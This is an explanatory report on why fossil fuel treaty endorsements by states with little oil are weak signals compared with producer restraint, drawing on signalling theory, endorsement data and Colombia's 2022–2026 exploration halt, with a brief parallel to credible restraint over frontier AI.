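# Fossil fuel and AI restraint pledges by states with little to give up, compared with restraint by producers

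## What makes a state's pledge cheap or costly

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement that would end new extraction of coal, oil and gas and phase out existing production. Governments have not yet negotiated a text. According to *COP31*, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's page for the November 2026 climate summit, "25+" nations are developing the treaty, and a conference in July 2027 is the place to advance a formal negotiating mandate. Most of the states that have formally endorsed the call to negotiate produce little or no fossil fuel.

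The duties in a fossil fuel treaty would fall on producers. *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?*, a sketch by Newell, Van Asselt and Daley for the treaty campaign, cites research under which the wealthiest producers would cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030 and stop by 2034. The poorest would cut output by 14% by 2030 and stop by 2050. A state with no wells or mines would give up, at most, the chance to open some later.

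Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. A few companies, called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest current level of capability, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Other governments can call for limits on work that nobody in their territory does. Whether such calls put any pressure on the states that host the labs depends partly on what makes a pledge believable, which economists and international relations scholars have studied for decades.

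### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without losing anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A Sender knows something that a Receiver does not and sends a message, and the Receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by behaving differently, the Sender gives only the broad range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the Receiver can learn.

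Suppose the damage from an activity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the Receiver wants to cut the activity by exactly the amount of the damage. The Sender knows the damage and always wants a cut that is 0.1 larger. The Receiver cannot trust an exact figure, because the Sender would inflate it, but can trust the words "low" and "high" if the line between them is at 0.3. The Receiver then cuts by 0.15, the middle of the lower range, after hearing "low", and by 0.65, the middle of the upper range, after hearing "high". A Sender who sees damage of exactly 0.3 wants a cut of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so does equally well with either word. If the Sender wants a cut that is larger by 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and the Receiver learns nothing.

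A costly signal is an act so costly that a state would take it only if it had the intention it states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send one. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a cost they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, such as punishment by voters for a broken promise. Or they can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when they mobilise troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) applies the distinction to institutions, which can commit a member to future conduct or give it a costly way to show what it already intends.

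Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's list was only half complete. Any cost falls either now or later, and it either depends on whether the state keeps its word or does not. That gives four combinations:

- **Sunk costs** fall now and are gone whatever the state does next. A government that pays a company to surrender a drilling licence sinks a cost.
- **Tied-hands costs** fall later, and only on a state that breaks its word. A treaty penalty for reopening a closed field would be one.
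- **Installment costs** fall later whether or not the state keeps its word. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory; for an oil producer it might be ten years of pensions already promised to laid-off workers.
- **Reducible costs** fall now, but the state recovers some of the value if it follows through. Quek's example is a civil defence programme, which makes a later war less costly. A producer that builds power lines for wind farms is in a similar position, since the lines are worth more if the phase-out goes ahead.

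A government that refuses new oil licences forgoes revenue each year. This loss looks like an installment cost, but the government can end it by issuing licences again. Quek treats such installments separately, arguing that a state that may well stop paying needs some form of tied hands to make its signal believable.

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text described one kind of cost, randomly set to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

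| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Depends on keeping one's word? | Credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made a threat more credible than one that cost nothing. High installment costs had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. For all three, a cost of 2 was no better than a cost of 0. One explanation, which Quek takes from Fearon, is that a low-cost signal suggests the sender could not bear a higher cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility both from 0 to 2 and from 2 to the high level.

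The advantage of reducible costs is less clear than it looks. At a cost of 0, the four threats were materially the same, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected the scores. Reducible costs started with the lowest score and ended almost level with tied hands. The experiments also concerned threats of war between imaginary countries, which are quite different from promises to leave oil in the ground. Even costless threats had some credibility, as 54% of those who read about one in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible.

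### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks 30% of states are serious about some cause. Signing a pledge brings any state 2 units of prestige. Acting on the cause, by signing and then complying, is worth 12 units to a serious state and nothing to the rest.

If states give up nothing by signing, a serious state gains 14 and any other state gains 2, so they all sign. The observer therefore learns nothing from a signature and still puts the chance that a signer is serious at 30%.

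If signing costs 10, a serious state still gains 2 + 12 − 10 = 4, but any other state would get 2 − 10 = −8 and so doesn't sign. Since only serious states sign, the observer becomes 100% confident that each signer is serious. Any cost between 2 and 14 would separate the states in the same way. Below 2, the prestige alone makes signing worthwhile for every state, and above 14 even serious states refuse.

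A pledge's cost depends on what the particular signer gives up. The same treaty might cost a large oil exporter 10 and a state without oil 0. Signing would then convince an observer that the exporter is sincere, but would leave the observer's estimate of the other state's sincerity at 30%. The state without oil may still be sincere, and the observer may have other reasons to think so, such as its exposure to rising seas, but its signature adds no further evidence.

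The example also assumes that insincere states have little to gain from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case where they have a great deal to gain. It considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is a narrower form of restraint than giving up the technology. A rival that expected such a threat might attack first. A United States that intended to dominate would have even more reason than a peaceful one to prevent that attack, so it would accept any upfront cost that a peaceful one would accept. In the paper's model, rivals therefore cannot use sunk or installment costs to tell the two apart.

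Tied hands and reducible costs can still work, because the state bears the loss only if it breaks its word. If the loss is at least as large as the gain from domination, even an aggressive government keeps its promise. The rival can then rely on that government's conduct without learning anything about its wishes. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them after a breach, but they doubt that any politically feasible deposit would be large enough if the gain were world dominance.

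### What cheap talk can still do

A statement that requires no sacrifice can be informative when the two sides want nearly the same thing. A fuel importer that tells other importers it plans to cut demand has little reason to mislead them. It has more reason to exaggerate to an exporter, so the exporter has more reason to doubt it.

*Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) builds on earlier models in which costless messages can convey information when they cover several issues, even though they could convey none about a single issue. The intuition is that a state can always claim that an issue matters enormously, but when it has to rank climate against debt relief, it can't move one up without moving the other down.

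Talk also helps states coordinate. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) distinguishes coordination games, where exploitation is not a serious danger, from mixed-motive games, where it is. Choosing a common format for reporting fuel production is close to a coordination game, because once most states have announced a format, the rest do best by using it too. Limiting production is a mixed-motive game. Each exporter would like the others to cut output while it sells more at the higher price, and an announcement doesn't remove that temptation. Announcements can still help exporters find one another and set a date to bargain. Patell and Guest similarly regard diplomacy as weak evidence of intentions but necessary for negotiating costlier commitments.

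### Selection effects and changes of government

A high rate of compliance does not necessarily show that a pledge works, because states may have pledged to do only what was easy. Downs and colleagues made this argument in response to scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They compared these scholars to a school board member who finds that orchestras make few mistakes despite a 75% cut in rehearsals, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

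Because states choose which treaties to join, a pledge attracts states that would have complied anyway. This selection effect makes their compliance weak evidence of the pledge's influence. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A ban on oil production has a depth of zero for a state that has never produced oil and had no plans to, even though that state will comply perfectly.

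Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, at least where states can gain by cheating. In a simple model of two states that start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues found that two periods of retaliation could support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation could support a cut of at most about 37%. They also discuss real agreements, including the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and Downs and colleagues cite research concluding that the protocol formalized reductions that polluters were already willing to make.

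Their measure depends on what a state would have done without the treaty, which they admit nobody can observe. They also concede that some arms treaties were deep but had no enforcement provisions, including START, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40%. They hesitate to count these as counterexamples because the baseline came from the earlier behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer existed.

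A state's preferences can also change after it sends a signal. Signalling models usually give each state a fixed "type", meaning a set of hidden preferences, so an observer who works out the type can rely on it afterwards. Patell and Guest call the failure of this assumption the type shift problem. A government may send an honest, costly signal and then lose office to people who want something else. In Patell and Guest's formal version, a rival can attack now and lose *c*, or wait and risk losing a much larger *V*. If the restrained government has a probability *p* of turning aggressive, waiting has an expected loss of *pV*, and the signal keeps the peace only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If *c* is 10 and *V* is 100, the signal fails when the chance of a change is above 10%.

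In the worked example, paying 10 to sign raises the observer's belief that the government is serious to 100% on the day of signing. If each election then has a one-in-four chance of replacing a serious government with one that does not care, and no chance of the reverse, the belief falls to 75% after one election and about 56% after two. Colombia stopped awarding exploration contracts in 2022. By September 2026 it had a new president, who announced that it would "fully" reopen exploration, according to MercoPress' *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia* (2026). Such a reversal does not prove that the first government was bluffing.

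### How a pledge can affect other states

So far, this section has covered what a pledge tells an observer about the state that signs it. Whether the pledge changes anyone else's behaviour is a separate question. A producer might prove its sincerity by giving up a fortune in oil revenue, only for its competitors to sell the oil instead. A state that gives up nothing might still have influence because it holds a vote, a market or a budget that a producer needs. Pressure can run through four main channels.

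Binding votes are the most direct way for states with little to give up to constrain producers. In many international bodies, a state that produces no oil has the same vote as Saudi Arabia, so a majority of such states could impose duties that fall mainly on producers. But few bodies let a majority bind the minority. The UN climate talks need consensus, which lets objectors stop a text but not impose one. In November 2026, the COP31 summit ended without an overarching agreement after the European Union and others rejected a draft that omitted fossil fuels (Inter Press Service, *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft*, 2026). A new treaty gives its members even less power over outsiders, since it generally binds only the states that join.

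States can also withhold markets or inputs. This is leverage in the strict sense, the ability to impose a loss on another state, or deny it something it needs, unless it changes course. A country that produces no oil may buy a great deal of it or make drilling equipment. Its refusal to trade hurts the producer more when the trade is large and the producer can't easily find another partner. The refusing state usually loses money too, through more expensive fuel or lost sales, so a pledge that would otherwise be free becomes costly. Newell and colleagues include trade measures among the harder ways to enforce a fossil fuel treaty.

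A state can help stigmatize an activity without having a vote or a trade relationship with the producer. If enough governments treat the activity as shameful, the producer's own voters, investors and future employees may come to agree. Even declarations by states that give up nothing could add up, because the effect depends on how many people hear and accept the message. This effect is also the hardest to demonstrate, since opinion may already have been shifting when the governments spoke.

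Governments can use finance to penalize or reward producers. They can refuse public loans and guarantees for new fields and press banks and insurers to do the same, or they can pay producers to stop. Newell and colleagues propose a Global Transition Fund, which could draw on redirected subsidies or a tax on fossil fuel profits. A rich state with no oil could back its pledge with substantial money in this way, while a small island state could at best ask others to do so.

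## The states that endorse the fossil fuel treaty

Vanuatu, a Pacific island country, was the first state to call for a fossil fuel treaty, in September 2022. Seventeen more had followed by November 2025, when Cambodia joined at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. Sixteen of the eighteen now produce essentially no oil or gas. The exceptions are Colombia and Pakistan.

The campaign's count has since grown to 30 nations developing the treaty, according to Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, a campaign statement of 22 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*, a Turkish news agency report, lists six recent additions: Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya, Nepal, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Looser counting may explain part of the increase. After Cambodia joined, Down To Earth's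 *COP30* (2025) reported 18 formal supporters and 10 observers, 28 in total, and Nepal was then one of the observers.

The table covers the 18 endorsing states. Many of the earlier endorsement dates come from press headlines collected by Fossil Fuel Treaty. The output figures are rounded estimates for about 2024, except for Timor-Leste's, which are zero because its last producing field, Bayu-Undan, closed in 2025.

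| State | Joined | Oil (thousand barrels a day) | Gas (billion cubic metres a year) | Coal (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu | September 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuvalu | November 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fiji | By September 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Niue | By September 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solomon Islands | By September 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tonga | By September 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigua and Barbuda | September 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
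| Timor-Leste | September 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colombia | December 2023 | 770 | 10 | 55 |
| Palau | December 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samoa | Late 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nauru | December 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marshall Islands | May 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Micronesia | By December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Bahamas | December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pakistan | December 2024 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
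| Cambodia | November 2025 | 0 | 0 | Very little |
| **All 18** | | **840** | **40** | **70** |
| **World** | | **97,000** | **4,100** | **9,100** |

### The bloc's share of world production

Dividing the bloc's output by the world's gives its share of each fuel:

| Fuel | With Colombia | Without Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 840 ÷ 97,000 = 0.87% | 70 ÷ 97,000 = 0.07% |
| Gas | 40 ÷ 4,100 = 0.98% | 30 ÷ 4,100 = 0.73% |
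| Coal | 70 ÷ 9,100 = 0.77% | 15 ÷ 9,100 = 0.16% |

The bloc produces about 4.6 exajoules of oil, gas and coal a year, or 0.9% of the world total of about 533. A million barrels of oil a day comes to about 2.1 exajoules over a year, a billion cubic metres of gas to about 0.036, and a million tonnes of coal to about 0.02, so the bloc's total is (0.84 × 2.1) + (40 × 0.036) + (70 × 0.02). Without Colombia, the bloc produces about 1.5 exajoules, or 0.3%, nearly all of it in Pakistan.

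These figures are rough, but even if any of them were off by 10 or 20%, the bloc would still account for around 1% of world production. Ghana, the largest producer among the six newcomers that Anadolu Ajansı names, produces roughly 130,000 barrels of oil a day. Adding Ghana would raise the bloc's share of world oil production, excluding Colombia, from 0.07% to about 0.2%.

The bloc is much larger when measured in votes. Seventeen of the 18 states are members of the United Nations (Niue is not), and they hold about 9% of the seats in the General Assembly.

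### What an endorsement requires

A state can currently endorse the treaty without taking any action at home, such as closing a well, refusing a licence or setting an end date. Fossil Fuel Treaty describes participating countries as showing support for an international agreement and a willingness to cooperate in achieving it. The campaign credits endorsing cities with more, saying they are taking steps to phase out fossil fuels themselves.

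Endorsing the fossil fuel treaty also creates no duty under international law. A state that signs a finished treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies. But the endorsing states have only called for negotiations, so there is no treaty text for this duty to apply to, and they can reject whatever the negotiators produce.

The proposed treaty is still some years from imposing duties on states. Fossil Fuel Treaty's *PROGRESS* sets out five phases: building the campaign, assembling a bloc of states, securing a formal mandate to negotiate, negotiating and ratifying a text, and monitoring compliance. The bloc hopes to advance the mandate at a conference in July 2027. The campaign expects negotiations to last 12 to 24 months, so even if they began right after the conference, they would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Each government would then have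 to ratify the text.

That timetable may be optimistic. The July 2027 conference is the second in a series that began in April 2026 in Santa Marta, Colombia. The first brought together 57 countries, and its organisers designed it for open discussion without pressure to reach binding agreements, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). Many governments attended because they would not have to commit to anything, and some may resist turning the series into a treaty negotiation.

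### Why states with little to give up sign

Most endorsers are highly exposed to climate damage. Hurricane Dorian cost the Bahamas at least $3.4 billion in 2019, according to Fossil Fuel Treaty's *The Bahamas joins bloc of countries* (2024). That was roughly a quarter of the country's annual economic output. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands consist of low coral islands that rising seas could make uninhabitable. These states earn nothing from producing fossil fuels, so a treaty that slowed warming would benefit them without costing them any royalties.

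This combination also produces a strong selection effect, and observers knew how exposed these states were before any of them signed.

Endorsing also attracts attention that small states otherwise struggle to get. Antigua and Barbuda and Timor-Leste announced their support on the main stage of the Global Citizen Festival, a charity concert in New York, as Common Dreams' *Two More Countries Join Growing Bloc of Nations* reported. The Marshall Islands did so at the opening plenary of a UN conference on small island states, according to Global Voices' *At UN SIDS4, Caribbean and Pacific nations reinforce call* (2024). Tuvalu, Colombia, Palau, Nauru and Cambodia all made their announcements during annual UN climate summits. At events with many similar speeches, an endorsement could give journalists something new to report. A government that sincerely wants a treaty also has good reason to announce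 its support where people will notice.

The larger endorsers are the most explicit about hoping for finance. When Cambodia joined, its representative said that developing countries could not make the transition alone and asked for climate finance, technology transfer and other support. Pakistan's climate coordinator described a phase-out "contingent on the provision of adequate financing and technology". For these governments, the proposed treaty is partly a way to request money, and a state that expects to receive more than it contributes has a reason to endorse it regardless of its views on oil.

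Rich countries have so far offered little encouragement. According to the campaign, the EU's climate commissioner said at COP31 that "any conversation on new fresh money is dead in the water". A researcher at the campaign accused European governments of demanding a mention of fossil fuels while blocking progress on finance. The Europeans and the endorsers may agree on the goal, but they disagree about who should pay.

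### Is endorsement really free?

A state without oil today might find some later, so joining the bloc could mean giving up future exploration. In the Bahamas, for example, a company drilled an exploratory well in 2020 and 2021 but found no commercial quantity of oil. The government joined the bloc almost four years later.

This cost depends on how likely a state is to find oil and how much its endorsement raises the chance of a binding ban. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that its waters hold a field worth $2 billion to the treasury. The right to look for it is worth about $100 million. If endorsing the treaty makes a binding ban on that field one percentage point more likely, the expected loss is about $1 million. Even that is probably too high, because a government that found oil could refuse to ratify. For a coral atoll with no known prospects, the loss is close to zero.

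Endorsing the treaty could be more expensive for these states if it causes friction with donors. Pacific leaders used a Commonwealth summit in October 2024 to press other members to endorse it, according to *COP29*, a report in the Australian campaigning newspaper Green Left. The report cites a campaign study which found that Britain, Australia and Canada dominate the Commonwealth's current and planned fossil fuel production. Australia is also the largest aid donor to the Pacific. Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands depend on long-term funding from the United States, the world's largest oil producer.

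There is little sign that donors have punished states for endorsing the fossil fuel treaty. Tuvalu's public call to negotiate one hasn't been enough to damage its most important relationship, which is with Australia. In November 2023, a year after Tuvalu's endorsement, the two countries signed a treaty that offered security guarantees and a route for Tuvaluans to live in Australia. Donors could still apply pressure in private, and fear of it may have kept other small states out of the bloc.

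The loss of scarce diplomatic staff time is more certain. The bloc's ministers or senior officials met at the climate summits of 2024, 2025 and 2026, while other negotiations on finance and adaptation needed the same people. Treaty talks would add to this work. If they took four two-week sessions, a country that sent two officials would use 16 working weeks of staff time, plus preparation and travel. A large foreign ministry could easily absorb this, but one with a dozen professional staff would have to drop other work.

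Attending international meetings on fossil fuels year after year is better evidence of commitment than the original signature. Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, has done the most of any non-producer. It is leading the 2027 conference with Ireland and will host part of the programme. It will not be able to recover most of the time and money it spends on the conference.

The treaty could also raise the price of fuel. Many small islands burn imported diesel to generate electricity, so their fuel bills would rise if producers cut output before the islands had built enough solar and wind power. If a country's fuel imports equal 10% of its national income and the price rises by a fifth, the country would pay an extra 2% of its income for the same fuel. This could easily be the largest cost that a non-producer faces, but endorsing the treaty doesn't itself impose it. The country would pay it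 only if the treaty worked, and would get less warming in exchange.

Calling these endorsements "costless" is a slight exaggeration. For most of the 18 states, endorsing the treaty takes some officials' time and carries a small risk of annoying a donor. A government that cared only modestly about the issue might accept that for the publicity, so an endorsement alone does little to show which governments care a great deal.

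### Timor-Leste

Timor-Leste, a country of about 1.4 million people between Indonesia and Australia, has a lot at stake even though it currently produces no oil or gas. Revenue from oil and gas in the Timor Sea built a sovereign wealth fund of roughly $18 billion, which pays for most of the state budget. The government now withdraws more than the fund earns, and the IMF and the World Bank have warned that the money could run out in the 2030s.

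The Timor-Leste government's main hope of replacing that income is Greater Sunrise, a large undeveloped gas field under the Timor Sea. Under a 2018 maritime boundary treaty with Australia, Timor-Leste would receive 70% of the government revenue from the field if a pipeline brought the gas to its own coast, or 80% if the gas went to Australia. The government endorsed the fossil fuel treaty in September 2023 and has continued to seek the field's development since then.

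Timor-Leste has endorsed opening negotiations on the treaty, but it has not offered to give up the valuable Greater Sunrise field. A treaty that ended all new extraction would rule out developing the field. In the negotiations, the government could ask for an exemption, a long delay or compensation. Campaigners have already cited a 2050 end date for the poorest producers. If the final text still banned the field, Timor-Leste could decline to join.

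The endorsement could even improve Timor-Leste's bargaining position, because taking part in the talks gives it a chance to be paid for leaving its gas in the ground without giving up the option to extract it. Suppose Greater Sunrise would earn the state $10 billion over its life. If the treaty produced a fund that offered $12 billion to leave the gas alone, Timor-Leste would gain $2 billion by accepting. If the fund offered nothing, the state could develop the field as planned.

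A country that draws most of its budget from petroleum can reasonably, and without hypocrisy, want the world to stop producing it and still refuse to go first without help. But the government's endorsement is weak evidence that it would leave the gas in the ground. A binding decision to do so, made before anyone had promised compensation, would be a costly signal.

### Pakistan, Cambodia and the newer producers

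Pakistan is the bloc's largest producer after Colombia, and its endorsement is the most heavily qualified. Its climate coordinator said the country was joining "to analyze the pros and the cons of the proposal". In its headline, the campaign said only that Pakistan had committed to discuss a just transition, whereas it described the Bahamas as joining a bloc that seeks to negotiate a treaty. The campaign still counts Pakistan as a full participant.

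In 2026 Pakistan was still awarding exploration licences, which it had never promised to stop doing. It has reason to keep exploring because it uses most of its gas at home and its older fields are declining. If it doesn't find more gas domestically, it may have to import liquefied gas or burn coal instead. If the treaty ended new extraction without funding alternatives, Pakistan would lose domestic energy as well as government revenue.

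Pakistan's licences show that the size of the bloc is a poor guide to its members' energy policies. A state that is studying the idea of a treaty while licensing new areas for exploration counts the same as one that has permanently closed its waters to drilling.

Cambodia went further in words, saying that it was ready to advance the principle of "no new drilling". It produced oil briefly in 2020 and 2021, but its small offshore field yielded far less than expected and the operator collapsed. Cambodia would lose something by giving up more drilling, but probably not very much.

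Ghana and Kenya may be better tests. Ghana has exported offshore oil since 2010, and Kenya has long hoped to develop the oil discovered in its Turkana region. If either stopped issuing licences after joining the bloc, it would give up income it could plausibly have earned.

### Has Colombia withdrawn?

Reports confirm that Colombia has left the Santa Marta coalition, the group of governments behind the conferences of 2026 and 2027, but not that it has left the treaty bloc, which is a separate body. Ireland's environment department confirmed the departure from the coalition in November 2026, PBS News reported, while Colombia's environment ministry and presidential office did not respond to questions. The Netherlands co-led the Santa Marta process with Colombia, and Ireland is about to take over with Tuvalu, but neither the Netherlands nor Ireland has endorsed the treaty.

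It is unclear whether Colombia still endorses the proposed treaty. President Gustavo Petro endorsed it in December 2023, after Colombia had stopped awarding exploration contracts, but his successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to revive oil and gas exploration. The new government may never formally withdraw the endorsement, since there is no treaty to leave and it can simply stop attending meetings. The bloc accounts for 0.9% of world production with Colombia and 0.3% without it.

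### The endorsers' case and the sceptics' reply

The endorsers claim moral standing on the grounds that they suffer most from a problem they did little to cause. Tuvalu's climate minister, Maina Talia, told the COP30 meeting that climate change "falls disproportionately in our countries". In Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Governments*, Vanuatu's president says that his country measures climate change "in human lives" rather than in degrees or tons of carbon. On this view, the harm Vanuatu suffers entitles it to ask producers for restraint, even though it has no oil of its own to give up.

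That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't explain why a producer would listen. Petro could make a different argument, because he led a country that depended on fossil fuels. He acknowledged that people might see his position as economic suicide and said Colombia was trying to prevent something worse. Without Colombia, the bloc has no large exporter that can tell others it has accepted the same sacrifice.

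Endorsers also hope to change what governments talk about. Large producers, notably the Gulf states and Russia, have repeatedly blocked fossil fuel language at the UN climate talks. As a result, only two outcomes since 1995 have mentioned the need to move away from coal, oil and gas, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate's coalition of the willing*. The 2021 outcome called for phasing down some coal power, and the 2023 outcome called for transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems. A dedicated treaty campaign keeps the subject under discussion between summits and gives ministers something specific to support.

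It is hard to say how much the endorsers contributed to this. When the 2023 language was adopted, the bloc had only 12 members, while more than 100 countries were calling for some form of phase-out. At COP31, ministers and envoys from 23 countries asked for the same language to return (Carbon Brief, *23 countries call for COP31 cover text*, 2026). The group included Panama, Tuvalu, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands, but also Germany, France, Britain and Brazil, and a Dutch minister led it. The summit then ended without a cover decision.

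Vanuatu's campaign at the International Court of Justice is stronger evidence than the treaty endorsements that small states can set an agenda. Vanuatu led the effort to get the UN General Assembly, where producers have no veto, to ask the court about states' climate duties. The Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, without needing the treaty endorsements. In July 2025 the court advised that a state may break international law by failing to act on fossil fuel production, including by granting licences and subsidies. The opinion isn't binding, but it gives lawyers and campaigners in every producer state a new argument.

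The most practical argument for the bloc is that it could secure a mandate to negotiate. States that meet outside the UN climate talks can write a text without the consent of the producers that block one there. At COP30, Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, cited as a precedent the treaty banning cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the UN's usual disarmament forum.

Sceptics can reply that moving the talks to avoid the producers' veto also leaves the producers out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, but Britain, France and Germany did, and they destroyed large stockpiles. The fossil fuel bloc has no comparable members. If all 18 states stopped pumping oil, the world would lose about 840,000 barrels a day, roughly as much as global demand grew in a typical year of the mid-2020s. Other producers could replace that. If Colombia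 has already left the bloc, the loss would be only about 70,000 barrels a day.

Antigua and Barbuda's prime minister, Gaston Browne, promised that the treaty "will be more than words", Common Dreams reported. For that to happen, the bloc will have to attract states that produce far more fossil fuel than its current members do, or find a way to penalize producers that stay out.

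## Colombia's halt on new exploration contracts, 2022 to 2026

Colombia is the only large fossil fuel exporter to have joined the treaty bloc, and it restrained its own industry before it joined. During the 2022 presidential campaign, Gustavo Petro promised to award no new licences for oil and gas exploration and to drop two fracking pilot projects. He took office in August 2022 and kept both promises for four years. His successor announced the reversal of both policies within two months of taking office.

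### What stopped and what continued

The government took several months to agree on a policy. In early October 2022, the vice-minister for mining and energy, Belizza Ruiz, said there would be no new contracts. The finance minister, José Antonio Ocampo, publicly replied that the government had not made that decision. In January 2023, the energy minister, Irene Vélez, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Colombia had "decided not to award new oil and gas exploration contracts". Edwards (2025) found in *The Petro government's big gamble on ending fossil fuel licensing* that no law, decree or specific policy backed these statements.

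In Michigan Public's *This oil producer announced it would move away from oil* (2025), mining lawyer Estefanny Pardo gave a slightly different account of the legal position, saying the government had issued decrees and resolutions when it should have asked Congress for a law. On either account, the next president could restart contracting without Congress.

The government probably needed no new legal instrument to stop offering new areas for exploration. Colombia's hydrocarbons agency, the Agencia Nacional de Hidrocarburos (ANH), sets the terms for exploration under a 2012 decree and follows the government's policy guidelines, as its outgoing president explained in a handover report (Velandia Sepulveda (2026), in *Acta de Informe de Gestión*). Petro's government sent Congress a bill to ban fracking but never got it to a vote.

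The halt did not affect existing contracts. Companies kept more than 330, under which they could continue exploring, drilling and investing. The government also wanted them to produce more. In May 2024 then finance minister Ricardo Bonilla announced a goal of one million barrels a day, up from about 777,000 in 2023. Officials also pressed companies to use old contracts on which they had done little work. In 2025 ANH regularised or reactivated nine contracts, against a target of six.

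ANH also kept studying where new oil and gas might be. Velandia Sepulveda reported a 2025 budget of about 126 billion pesos, or roughly $30 million, for a project to identify exploration opportunities, mainly in gas. A later government that wanted to offer new areas would have recent geological data to show companies.

Petro's government gave up possible future production while trying to raise current production. This was still restraint, because Colombia could have profited from new contracts. The previous government had signed about 70 in four years. But halting new contracts was a much smaller sacrifice than closing wells would have been.

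### What Colombia stood to lose

Energy and mining brought in about 56% of Colombia's export income and a third of its foreign investment, according to Edwards. They also made up around 7% of the economy and provided more than half a million formal jobs. These figures include coal, and Colombia is South America's largest coal producer.

Oil and gas alone accounted for about 35% of Colombia's exports and 10% of government revenue, according to International Monetary Fund estimates cited in S&P Global's *Pro-business presidential win could unlock Colombia's oil and gas sector* (2026). Teaching slides from Universidad Sergio Arboleda (2025) put the export share at 31%, averaged over several years, and the share of royalties at 68% for 2025 and 2026. Royalties pay for schools, roads and other projects in the regions.

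Almost all of this income came from contracts that companies already held, so the halt threatened only the income from new contracts. An onshore project takes about six years to reach commercial production, according to Mi Putumayo's *Infografia Entorno y Competitividad* (2026). A contract signed at the end of 2022 would therefore have produced its first oil around the end of 2028, more than two years after Petro left office. His government bore the political damage from the halt, but most of the lost revenue will fall on later governments. The loss resembles an installment cost that begins only after the signaller has left office.

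ANH's data allow a rough estimate of that loss. From 2019 to 2022, new discoveries added about 45 million barrels to Colombia's proven oil reserves, the quantity that companies have at least a 90% chance of recovering commercially. If Colombia eventually lost the same amount because of four years without new contracts, the loss would equal about two months of current output, worth around $3 billion at $70 a barrel before extraction costs.

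The true figure could be several times higher. Companies usually book only part of a field as proven when they first report it, and one large offshore gas discovery would be worth more than all of those barrels. Colombia recently had such a discovery at Sirius, which the Brazilian state oil company Petrobras and Colombia's Ecopetrol are developing under an older contract. Sirius may hold 6 trillion cubic feet of gas, compared with Colombia's proven gas reserves of 1.7 trillion at the end of 2025.

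### Oil held steady while gas fell

The table uses annual data from ANH's *Histórico de Reservas 2007 2025*, with oil output converted to barrels a day. Reserves are proven reserves at the end of each year.

| Year | Oil output (thousand barrels a day) | Oil reserves (million barrels) | Gas sold (billion cubic feet) | Gas reserves (billion cubic feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,005 | 2,002 | 417 | 4,361 |
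| 2019 | 885 | 2,041 | 391 | 3,163 |
| 2021 | 737 | 2,039 | 395 | 3,164 |
| 2022 | 753 | 2,073 | 392 | 2,817 |
| 2023 | 778 | 2,020 | 386 | 2,373 |
| 2024 | 773 | 2,035 | 351 | 2,064 |
| 2025 | 745 | 2,020 | 290 | 1,717 |

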